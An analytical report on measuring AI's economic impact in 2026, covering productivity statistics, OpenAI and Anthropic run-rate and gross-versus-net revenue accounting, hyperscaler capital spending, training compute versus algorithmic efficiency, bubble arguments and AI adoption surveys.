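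None of these can easily isolate the effect of AI, because the firms that adopted it first, such as software companies, were already growing quickly. Results for the information sector are especially hard to interpret because it sells AI as well as using it. A software company that sells more AI subscriptions with the same staff becomes more productive in the statistics even if its customers gain nothing.

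Surveys of managers give a more favourable picture than the accounts do. In *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), US executives reported productivity gains from AI and expected larger ones, but the measured gains were smaller than executives perceived. The measured gains seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand rather than from cutting costs. Some of the gap between perceived and measured gains may be optimism, and some may be improvements in quality that firms' sales figures do not yet reflect. A Federal Reserve note from July 2026 gives another reason for delay. An AI model may be able to do a single task cheaply, but it can't take on a whole workflow until the firm connects it to the firm's own systems, and making that connection is often expensive.

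The economist Alex Imas originally wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a post he updates as evidence arrives, that the gains found in individual studies were not yet visible in national statistics. He changed his mind in March 2026, after a large upward revision to the national figures. The Federal Reserve paper, published later, still found only small effects, so Imas and the Federal Reserve staff seem to disagree more about the cause of the faster growth than about its size.

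The measurement problems above affect productivity too. If GDP growth is 0.3 points too low because of Nvidia, productivity growth is too low by about the same amount, although the missing growth comes from designing AI chips and not from using AI. Economists had a similar problem with computers, and argued for years about why rapid advances in information technology did not appear in the statistics. BEA's *Early Estimates of AI’s Economic Impact* notes that better data and methods eventually showed these advances to be a major source of US growth. One of the improvements was a change of definition in 1999, when BEA began counting software purchases as investment.

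## The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic

Statistical offices need years to measure a new industry, but revenue figures for the two largest AI developers appear every few weeks. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, earn money from subscriptions and from selling access to their models. Most published figures are run rates that the companies gave to investors or that journalists got from people who had seen them. In October 2026 Anthropic had to publish full accounts because it was about to sell shares to the public, so forecasters can now check its earlier run rates.

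### From four weeks of sales to a year

Both companies annualize revenue by multiplying four weeks of it by 13, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, which draws on reporting by The Information. Anthropic treats subscriptions separately and multiplies one month of subscription revenue by 12. For example, if Anthropic earned $4 billion from usage in four weeks and $1.1 billion from subscriptions in a month, its annualized revenue would be 4 × 13 + 1.1 × 12 = $65.2 billion. These figures are invented but about the right size.

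A run rate based on four weeks of revenue is better than one based on a calendar month. Every four-week period has the same number of weekends, when businesses presumably use the models less, and 13 of these periods cover 364 days. Twelve Februaries cover 336 days and twelve Marches cover 372, so the choice of month alone can change the result by 11%. But multiplying four weeks of revenue by 13 also multiplies any unusual spending. A customer that spends $10 million on a one-off project in those weeks adds $130 million to the run rate.

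Usage made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra. Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. At the end of September, customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future revenue, about two months' worth at the run rate at that time. Anthropic estimates that customers who break its rules account for 5–7% of revenue, which it would lose if it enforced those rules strictly.

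For a company growing this fast, the choice of period matters more than any of these details. In autumn 2026 an analyst could have put any of four figures for Anthropic in a column headed "annual revenue":

| Measure | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue in calendar 2025 | 4.6 |
| Revenue in the 12 months to September 2026 | 35.3 |
| Third-quarter revenue times four | 67.8 |
| Run rate at the end of October (Sacra's estimate) | 80 |

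### Principals and agents

Both developers also sell through cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Under US accounting rules, how a company records such a sale depends on whether it is the principal or the agent. The principal controls the service before the customer receives it and records the whole price as revenue (gross). An agent arranges for another party to supply the service and records only its own share (net). To decide who controls the service, accountants consider signs such as who is responsible for delivering it and who sets the price.

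Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI model through a cloud company, which keeps $20. The developer's other costs are $60.

| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Cloud company's share, recorded as an expense | $20 | $0 |
| Other costs | $60 | $60 |
| Profit | $20 | $20 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 20% | 25% |

The cash is the same either way. Gross accounting makes the company look larger and net accounting makes it look more profitable.

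Anthropic considers itself the principal in sales through cloud companies, so it records the full price as revenue and the cloud companies' shares as sales and marketing costs. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal in sales on Microsoft's cloud and records only its own share as revenue. Accounting professor Francine McKenna, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, considers both choices defensible because companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions depending on their contracts.

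When a customer buys $1 of OpenAI's models through a cloud partner, OpenAI records 20 cents as revenue, according to *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI's revenue, but hasn't yet eclipsed it* (Albergotti, 2026). The gross figure for those sales is therefore five times the net one. OpenAI also pays Microsoft a separate 20% of its revenue, and it reports revenue before deducting that payment. So OpenAI's figure is gross for the sales it makes itself and net for the sales Microsoft makes.

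The choice also affects industry totals. If Microsoft records the whole $100 and OpenAI records its $20, the two companies' revenues add up to $120 although the customer paid $100. An industry total should deduct only the $20 that both companies recorded.

Dubach deducted $11 billion for OpenAI's models sold through Microsoft. If customers paid that amount, OpenAI's run rate included only about $2.2 billion of it, so his total left out the other $8.8 billion.

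### The $8 billion dispute

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced that its run rate had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who collects these statements. Days later OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, called the figure "inflated" in a memo to staff, according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). She estimated the excess at about $8 billion, according to Nusca's *OpenAI revenue chief accuses rival Anthropic of goosing revenue projections* (2026). That would make Anthropic's run rate about $22 billion, 27% lower than announced.

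Anthropic says it is the principal in each of these sales and can therefore record the full price. A source familiar with its finances later told Axios that switching to net revenue would lower the total by 6–10%. On $30 billion, that is $1.8–3 billion, far less than Dresser's $8 billion.

Neither estimate comes from a neutral party, but the lower one, 6–10%, is more plausible than 27%. A switch would remove 27% of Anthropic's revenue only if cloud companies kept 27 cents of every dollar it records, including what customers pay it directly. If half its sales went through partners, the partners would have to keep 53% of the price. For a 6–10% reduction, they would have to keep only 12–20%.

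The $8 billion may refer to OpenAI. Two days before the memo, Albergotti reported that OpenAI would add up to $8 billion to its own run rate by counting gross. That fits the estimate by bank analysts that customers spent $11 billion through partners. If OpenAI records 20% of those sales as revenue, an unrecorded $8 billion implies sales of $10 billion. Adding the $8 billion would have raised OpenAI's run rate from roughly $25 billion to $33 billion, which is why Albergotti concluded that Anthropic had not yet overtaken OpenAI.

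Harrison Rolfes of the data firm PitchBook, quoted in Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds*, thought that neither company's run rate would survive a proper audit. Auditors would not normally sign off a run rate anyway, because US accounting rules do not define one. Still, the run rates match the revenue that followed fairly well.

### How $70 billion became $50 billion

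On September 29, the Axios story *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue, used here to mean its run rate, was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion. The first figure was higher because investors had wanted a number they could compare directly with Anthropic's, and someone had raised OpenAI's run rate to include the full price of sales through partners. OpenAI itself gave investors the lower number for September, according to *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

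The next day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected to reach a run rate of $70 billion by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026). If the December figure is on OpenAI's usual basis, OpenAI expected growth of 40% in three months, but comparing it with the $70 billion figure for September would suggest no growth.

The $20 billion difference also changes the comparison with Anthropic. Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion at the end of July to about $80 billion at the end of October, so it was probably around $75 billion in September.

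| September 2026, $ billion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As each company reports it | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Both net | 68–71 | 50 | 18–21 |
| Both gross | 75 | 70 | 5 |

Over the summer, Axios considered only the second row and concluded that accounting could not explain most of the gap. Converting OpenAI's figure instead removes most of the gap. The two developers were nearly level in gross revenue, which better measures what customers spend on each developer's models, but Anthropic was well ahead in net revenue, which better measures what each developer keeps.

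A third figure to reconcile is OpenAI's third-quarter revenue, which The Next Web reported in November as $10 billion, or $40 billion annualized. A run rate of $50 billion in September is compatible with this if sales rose steeply during the quarter. September would have brought in about $4.2 billion, leaving $5.8 billion for July and August together, a run rate of about $35 billion. That is a large jump, but Mills reported that OpenAI's sales to businesses had more than doubled since July. Rounding could also account for some of it. The $50 billion run rate is thus a fair description of September, but it is 25% higher than the annualized revenue for the whole quarter.

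### The combined series

Adding the two companies' revenue together removes the effect of customers moving from one to the other. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) does this for the research group Epoch AI. The series starts small, with OpenAI reaching a run rate of $1 billion during 2023 and Anthropic earning $41 million in that whole year. The last row below, which is not Epoch AI's, adds Sacra's estimate for Anthropic to OpenAI's $50 billion. The OpenAI figure is for September, so the total may be a little low.

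| Date | Combined run rate ($ billion) | Growth since the previous row, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | 2.1 | |
| Start of 2025 | 6.5 | 3.1-fold |
| Start of 2026 | 30 | 4.7-fold |
| August 2026 | 105 | 7.5-fold |
| End of October 2026 | about 130 | about 3-fold |

You and Bye extrapolated the 7.5-fold annual rate from revenue growth of 3.5-fold in a little over seven months. They also noticed that growth was probably slowing within 2026, since total revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again. The last row suggests that growth slowed further, although the dates are too vague and the period too short for the exact rate to be reliable.

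Anthropic's filing confirms the slowdown. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $386 million for 2024, $4.585 billion for 2025, $4.731 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and $11.555 billion for the second. An amendment in November added $16.956 billion for the third. Quarterly growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Price cuts explain a little of this fall, as Anthropic estimated that they reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, and growth would have been 52% without them. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals', and predicts that growth will pick up again.

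Forecasters can also use the quarterly figures to test the run rates. OpenAI has not filed accounts, so the table includes only its third quarter, which comes from The Next Web's report.

| 2026 | Quarterly revenue times four ($ billion) | Run rate reported around then ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first quarter | 18.9 | 19 (March) |
| Anthropic, second quarter | 46.2 | 47 (May) |
| Anthropic, third quarter | 67.8 | 65 (end of July) |
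| OpenAI, third quarter | 40 | over 40 (August) |

In all four pairs, the two figures are within about 5% of each other. A run rate from the end of a quarter would match much less closely. Anthropic's run rate had passed $30 billion by early April, compared with $18.9 billion for the first quarter. Multiplying the two companies' combined third-quarter revenue by four gives $108 billion, compared with You and Bye's $105 billion for August.

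The 2025 accounts allow a similar test. If a run rate grows at a constant percentage rate over a year, revenue for the year is the difference between the starting and ending run rates divided by the natural logarithm of their ratio. The combined run rate went from $6.5 billion to $30 billion in 2025, which gives 23.5 ÷ 1.53 = $15.4 billion. Actual revenue was $17.7 billion, with $4.6 billion from Anthropic and $13.07 billion from OpenAI. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, the OpenAI figure comes from an audited statement that became public through the journalist Ed Zitron. Revenue was 15% higher than the run rates implied, probably because growth was faster early in the year. Even so, the year-end run rate of $30 billion was 1.7 times what the companies earned during the year.

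These tests show that the arithmetic is sound, but they don't show that the two companies' figures are comparable, because each company's quarterly accounts follow the same gross or net method as its run rate. The choice of method hardly affects growth if it is applied consistently. The combined run rate rose 2.3-fold, from $55 billion at the end of March to about $125 billion in September. Adding OpenAI's uncounted partner sales, $8 billion in April and $20 billion in September, gives $63 billion and $145 billion, also a 2.3-fold increase. Switching methods partway distorts growth. Comparing OpenAI's $25 billion in February with its gross figure of $70 billion in September suggests 2.8-fold growth, but the like-for-like increase was twofold.

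Each company's revenue trend is less stable than the combined trend. Epoch AI fitted growth rates of 3.4-fold a year for OpenAI and tenfold for Anthropic to data up to early 2026, and estimated that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in August 2026, at about $43 billion. On reported figures, Anthropic was ahead by May, which was within Epoch AI's wide range of February 2026 to April 2027 for the overtaking.

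### Revenue is not value added

The combined series measures sales, and much of the money goes straight to other firms. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion, or 58% of its revenue, on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the quarter's operating loss to computing rented for short periods at high prices. Most of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure is also counted as cloud companies' revenue, an overlap that Dubach left in his total.

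OpenAI is a more extreme case. Close to half of its $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft, more than the $13.07 billion it received from all its customers. By the simple definition in the five-firm chain, its value added was negative. National accountants would reach a higher figure because they treat much of the training spending as investment. Either way, revenue alone isn't enough to work out OpenAI's contribution to GDP.

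### What the series leaves out

You and Bye cite an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that the whole generative AI industry had a revenue run rate of about $175 billion in June 2026, after removing double counting. OpenAI and Anthropic had roughly $80 billion then, a little under half. The rest presumably belongs to cloud companies, application makers and the developers that do not report AI revenue separately.

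Google and Meta are the most important of those developers. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August 2026, and Google has also put Gemini into its search engine, office software and phones, so much of its AI revenue comes from advertising or from subscriptions to products that existed before. Meta also earns its money mainly from advertising. If a user cancels a $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription because the assistant in Google's search results is good enough, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic falls by that amount, and no other AI figure necessarily rises.

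Chinese developers add less revenue than their models' popularity would suggest. You and Bye found that every dedicated model developer apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, including the Chinese ones, had a run rate below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026. This seems inconsistent with CAICT's estimate of about $12 billion for China's models and frameworks segment in 2025. Large companies such as Alibaba, which are not dedicated AI developers, may explain much of the difference, and CAICT's segment may include more than model sales.

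Many Chinese models also have open weights, so anyone can download and run them, often without paying the developer. Sacra's examples are Cursor, a coding tool whose own model builds on one from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and Fireworks, an American company that runs Moonshot's models for its customers. Customers pay Cursor and Fireworks. A company that moves $10 million of work from Claude to an open-weight model on its own servers may use as much AI as before, but the combined series falls by $10 million.

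The other large omission is free use. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, and those on the free version have mostly brought in no revenue. This may be changing, because OpenAI has begun testing advertisements in the free version and in its cheap "Go" subscription. If advertising becomes a substantial business, OpenAI's revenue will rise even if its users' behavior stays the same.

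## Spending on data centres and chips

OpenAI and Anthropic together earned about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. In the same quarter Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, the four largest hyperscalers, spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure, mostly data centres and the servers inside them. Public companies have to report this spending every quarter, so it is one of the best-documented figures for the AI economy. It is less clear how much of the spending is for AI, or how much AI progress results from it.

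### What the hyperscalers spend

In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) collects the figures from company reports. Microsoft's quarterly numbers in this table are his total minus the other three companies' figures.

| | Third quarter of 2026 ($ billion) | Growth in a year | Plan for 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 118% | 220 |
| Google | 51.4 | 114% | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | about 45 | about 30% | 170 |
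| Meta | 34.9 | 80% | 135–145 |
| Total | over 210 | 84% | 720–740 |

The quarter's total is 84% of what the four companies spent in all of 2024, which implies they spent about $250 billion that year. They raised their spending plans for 2026 from at least $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion in October. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion in October and attributed the cut to delays in "third party capacity deliveries". A cut in planned spending can therefore result from late deliveries rather than weak demand.

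Estimates of capital expenditure also differ in what they count. In July, the data firm FactSet estimated hyperscaler spending in 2026 at about $800 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026), while the four companies' own plans that month came to $720–745 billion. FactSet included finance leases (long rentals that accountants treat like purchases) and customer prepayments. Dubach's May figure of $690 billion covers a fifth company, Oracle. All these totals leave out some construction. Meta owns 20% of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost about $41 billion, and will rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Other investors are paying the remaining $33 billion or so.

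The totals also include spending that has nothing to do with AI. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, accounts for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion, or 65%. (Fitzgerald gives the share as 73%, which doesn't match his dollar amounts.) The other $27.6 billion includes spending on warehouses and delivery. His growth rates imply that Amazon spent about $11 billion outside AWS in the second quarter. If so, spending outside AWS rose by $16 billion, which is more than 40% of the rise in the four companies' total. Some of that money may pay for AI in Amazon's shops, but anyone who reports the $210 billion as AI spending counts all of it as AI.

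Cloud data centres also run a lot of ordinary software. Dubach estimates that $400–500 billion of his $690 billion total is for AI, which leaves 28–42% for everything else. His split is a judgement rather than a measurement, and a precise split may not exist. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that customers who spend more on AI also buy more ordinary computing and storage.

### Chip sales inside the total

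Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data centre products in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. Its main American competitors are AMD and Broadcom. Early in 2026 AMD's data centre business, which also sells ordinary server processors, took in $5.8 billion a quarter, and Broadcom's AI chips took in $8.4 billion. Together that was less than 25% of Nvidia's data centre revenue at the time.

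Adding Nvidia's $107.6 billion to the hyperscalers' $210 billion would give $318 billion and count many chips twice, because the hyperscalers' capital expenditure includes the chips they buy from Nvidia. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's regulatory filing, hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of the sales. Subtracting these leaves about $258 billion. This is approximate, because Nvidia's quarter ends almost four weeks after theirs and its hyperscale customers may include companies other than these four.

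The remaining $47.5 billion of Nvidia's sales went to smaller cloud companies, industrial firms and other businesses. Some of that overlaps with the $210 billion too. CoreWeave buys Nvidia's chips and rents them to Microsoft, and if Microsoft treats the rental as a finance lease, its capital expenditure also includes the chips.

Sales to these smaller buyers grew 195% in a year. If Nvidia grouped its customers the same way a year ago, sales to hyperscalers grew about 71%, and their share of its data centre revenue fell from 69% to 56%. A forecaster who follows only the hyperscalers therefore misses the fastest-growing part of the market.

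### From dollars to computing capacity

Spending on data centres can lead to better AI by buying chips, which provide computing capacity. Developers use part of that capacity to train models, and better methods let them get more from each operation. Growth in spending is a reliable guide to progress only if chip prices, capacity per chip, the share of capacity used for training and the efficiency of methods stay the same, and all four changed in 2026.

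Baker's *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026) notes that prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter, after falling for decades. Rainey reported that investment in computers, adjusted for price changes, grew at a rate of 37.4% in the same GDP data. Spending in dollars therefore grew at a rate of about 55% (1.374 × 1.131 ≈ 1.55), and higher prices account for more than a quarter of that growth. The price and investment figures come from BEA's first estimate and may have changed a little, since BEA later revised business investment upwards, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) points out that much of the equipment was imported, which reduces its effect on GDP but not on capacity.

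This reversed the earlier trend. PIIE estimated that in 2024 and 2025 spending on AI computing grew 2.4-fold a year and capacity grew threefold, so each dollar bought about 25% more capacity every year. At that rate, $100 that bought 100 units of capacity one year would buy 125 the next. If prices instead rose 13%, it would buy 88. The comparison is rough because BEA's index covers all computers, including office PCs, and new AI chips may still offer more computing per dollar. But a forecaster who assumed the old trend would continue through 2026 probably overestimated how much capacity the hyperscalers were adding.

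One reason spending doesn't track computing capacity is a shortage of memory chips. Carollo and colleagues found that demand from data centres had pushed up memory prices, and expected some prices to rise further while demand exceeds what factories can make. Another reason is Nvidia's profit margin. Its gross margin was 74.8% in the third quarter, so only about a quarter of what customers paid covered the cost of making the products. A company that designs its own chips, as Google does, avoids part of that margin and can get the same capacity for less money, so two hyperscalers with equal budgets may get very different amounts of computing.

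Buildings are another reason estimates differ. In the third quarter Google spent about 65% of its technical infrastructure budget on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centres, which add no computing until Google installs servers in them.

### From capacity to trained models

Carollo and colleagues divide the use of data centre capacity into research, training and inference, which means running a finished model for its users. Research is mostly small experimental training runs. Developers then produce the new model in one large training run, using the methods that worked in the small ones.

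Developers have rarely disclosed how much of their computing goes to each use. Gartner forecasts that inference will make up 55% of rented AI computing in 2026 and training 45%, and the hyperscalers also use AI to rank posts and choose advertisements. So more than half of all AI capacity probably serves users. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing. If other developers regularly published the same measurement, forecasters would not have to guess.

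The final training run for a model can be very cheap by comparison. For example, a run might take 10²⁶ operations, or single steps of arithmetic. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training. At 40% of that speed, the run takes about 70 million chip-hours, which cost about $210 million at an assumed rent of $3 an hour. That is one-thousandth of what the four hyperscalers spent in the third quarter, and about 2% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure. The full cost of a model is much higher because it includes experiments and failed runs.

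Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that outside estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high, and that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

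Vladimir Nesov, an outside estimator, had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips. After the announcement, he halved his guess to 25,000 in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong. He also notes that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and he thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably took more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

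Anthropic's models may also be unusual. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. The company has an interest in that claim, but its statement also supports its proposal to lower the threshold for regulating large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, which would bring more of its own models under the rules.

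### How much came from better methods

Epoch AI has produced the best-known outside estimates. In 2024 it estimated that the computing used to train the largest models was growing four- to fivefold a year, and that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Three years of growth at that rate from GPT-4 would give more than 10²⁷ operations, over ten times Anthropic's figure. If a model used 10²⁶ operations three years after GPT-4, growth would have been about 1.7-fold a year.

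Estimates also vary for algorithmic efficiency, which is how much less computing a newer method needs to reach the same capability. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that it triples every year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate a gain of about sixfold a year. Multiplying the growth in computing by the growth in efficiency gives growth in "effective compute". The last column gives the share of that growth, in proportional terms, that comes from better methods.

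| Growth in training compute per year | Growth in efficiency per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Share from better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 3-fold | 13.5-fold | 42% |
| 4.5-fold | 6-fold | 27-fold | 54% |
| 1.7-fold | 3-fold | 5.1-fold | 67% |
| 1.7-fold | 6-fold | 10.2-fold | 77% |

Kaplan's statement fits the lower two rows, where better methods account for two-thirds or more of the growth. Epoch AI's older estimates suggest a split closer to even. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because Epoch AI's trend covers the largest models from any developer, while Kaplan's statement describes most of Anthropic's. But a forecaster who estimated Anthropic's progress from its training budget would have missed most of the cause.

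OpenAI's data also show progress speeding up in a way that 2026 spending can't explain. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before its later stages of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the logarithm of this loss, on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The change came in February, before the chips that hyperscalers bought over the summer could have had any effect. Larger training runs on older chips may explain part of it.

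Spending still matters, because researchers need computing to find better methods. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, doubling the computing available for experiments, with the same labour, raises the rate by 37% (2^0.45 is 1.37). He applies the model to an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. If Anthropic also expanded its computing for experiments in step with the help its researchers got from AI, the share due to AI falls below half. This result depends on that expansion, which Tadepalli infers from the company's incentives.

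Some methods also work well only at large scale. In an invented example from Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, a technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. An analyst could credit the gain to the technique or to the extra computing that made it worthwhile. So the shares in the table are less exact than they look, and they understate what spending contributes.

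### Revenue as a share of capital expenditure

Capital expenditure is better read as investors' forecast than as a measure of AI today. Dubach puts the delay between building capacity and earning revenue from it at 18–24 months, so the revenue from data centres that companies paid for in 2026 depends on what customers buy in 2028. Executives see orders before outsiders do, and they back their expectations with a lot of money. But they are forecasting demand for computing, and they may also build because they fear having too little capacity more than having too much.

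One test of the forecast is to divide AI revenue by capital expenditure. In May Dubach got 9.2% using only revenue that companies had documented in filings or dollar disclosures, and 17.8% using the full sum of run rates after his deductions. Three changes bring these figures up to the autumn:

- Plans for 2026 have risen, so capital expenditure is now $730 billion, the middle of the four companies' range.
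- Anthropic has published its accounts, so its revenue now counts as documented. Its third quarter times four is $67.8 billion, which raises the documented total from $63.2 billion to $131 billion.
- In the full sum, OpenAI's and Anthropic's run rates for September, $50 billion and about $75 billion, replace the $44 billion that Dubach used. The total rises from $123 billion to $204 billion.

| | Spring 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
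|---|---|---|
| Documented revenue | 9% | 18% |
| Documented revenue, with Anthropic included both times | 12% | 18% |
| Full sum of run rates | 18% | 28% |

The first row doubles, partly because it counts Anthropic for the first time. The second row removes this effect, and the ratio still rises by half. Revenue has therefore grown faster than spending plans since the spring.

The autumn ratios are still rough. Holding Microsoft's and Amazon's AI revenue at its spring level pushes them down, while counting some of AI developers' payments to cloud companies twice and omitting Oracle's spending pushes them up. If Oracle spends $50 billion, including it would lower the 28% ratio to 26%. Removing non-AI spending, using the middle of Dubach's range, would raise the 18% ratio to about 28% and the 28% ratio to about 43%.

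The choice of year makes an even bigger difference. If revenue follows construction by about two years, the revenue of autumn 2026 should be compared with the $250 billion that the four companies spent in 2024. Documented revenue is then 52% of spending, and the full sum is 82%. This comparison makes the companies look slightly better than they should, because some of what they built in 2025 is already earning money.

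The ratio of revenue to capital expenditure is low whenever building speeds up, even if the investments are just as good. Suppose every dollar of capital expenditure brings in 50 cents a year for six years, starting two years after the company spends it. A company that spends $100 every year eventually earns $300 a year, or 300% of its annual spending. A company that starts with $100 and doubles its spending each year spends $800 in the fourth year, when only the $300 it spent in the first two years is bringing in money. It earns $150 that year, or 19% of its spending. Forecasters should therefore expect a low ratio in a boom, whether or not the boom is a bubble.

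Dubach's standard for success is that documented revenue should reach about $250 billion by 2028. That required growth of about 73% a year from his May figure, but it requires about 38% a year from $131 billion, well below the recent growth of AI revenue. The standard rises with spending, however. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, and revenue would have to reach about $360 billion by 2029 to cover that spending equally well.

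### The comparison with 1990s telecoms

People who think AI spending is a bubble often compare it with the late 1990s, when telecoms companies laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed and many went bankrupt. Dubach writes that revenue peaked at roughly 28% of capital expenditure then, and that AI is doing worse. But on the updated figures, the full sum of run rates has also reached 28% of capital expenditure.

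The 28% telecoms figure is too doubtful to support either conclusion. Dubach gives no source for it and doesn't say which companies it covers. It can't describe the whole industry, because ordinary phone service brought in much more than the phone companies invested. It may cover only the new fibre networks, or it may be the inverse ratio, capital expenditure as a share of revenue. Forecasters shouldn't use it as a warning threshold until someone documents its source and coverage.

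The better arguments for a bubble concern cash flow, debt and revenue, and don't need the comparison. The four hyperscalers had $62 billion of free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) in the year to September 2026, down 70% from a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, so they have to fund more of their building from savings or debt. Bank analysts expect about $1.5 trillion of AI-related borrowing, according to Dubach. Gartner estimates that AI data centres will earn less than half of the revenue they need through 2030. Baker also calls AI a bubble and thinks its collapse would hurt the wider economy, because both investment and consumer spending now depend on it.

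Data-centre equipment also wears out faster than fibre. Much of the fibre laid in the 1990s was still usable when demand caught up. Google expects its servers and networking equipment to last six years, so if demand arrives late, much of the money spent on them will be lost.

The reply to the bubble argument is that the fibre laid in the telecoms boom sat unused, while AI companies are short of capacity today. Memory is scarce, and Anthropic paid high prices for short-term computing in the third quarter. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reports strong cloud growth at both companies. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AWS to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and told investors "We can fund this plan". He has an interest in saying so, but Amazon has a large business to pay for the plan, unlike many of the telecoms companies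 that failed.

Better methods could raise or lower the need for data centres. Meta expects to make Muse, its AI product, more than ten times cheaper to run within a year. The new data centres will fill up if cheaper AI leads people to use much more of it, but companies will need fewer of them if use grows more slowly than efficiency. Fibre had a similar problem when better optical equipment let each strand carry many times more traffic, which made the glut worse.

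The current shortage is good evidence that companies didn't overbuild in 2024, but it is weak evidence about whether they are overbuilding now. If they are, the price of renting AI chips would probably fall before capital expenditure does, because companies have already committed to much of that spending. Google alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September.

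## Surveys of who uses AI

Demand for the new data centres depends partly on how many firms and workers use AI, and how heavily. Several organisations' estimates of US adoption in the same month range from 17% to 78%.

November 2025 is the best month to compare, because three surveys and a payments index all cover it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, describes the surveys. The Census Bureau asks firms, a group of economists asks workers, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asks executives. The payments index comes from Ramp, which supplies corporate cards and bill-payment software, and measures the share of Ramp's customers that pay for AI. *Business AI adoption flatlines* (Ramp, 2025) puts that share at 45%. The consultancy McKinsey gets a higher rate than any of these, but its survey covers 97 countries and dates from May and June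 2026, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026).

| Source | What counts as adoption | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | The firm used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 17% of firms |
| Survey of workers | The person uses generative AI for their job | 41% of workers |
| Ramp | The firm paid for an AI product that month | 45% of Ramp's customers |
| Atlanta Fed | The firm uses AI, according to an executive | 78%, weighted by employment |
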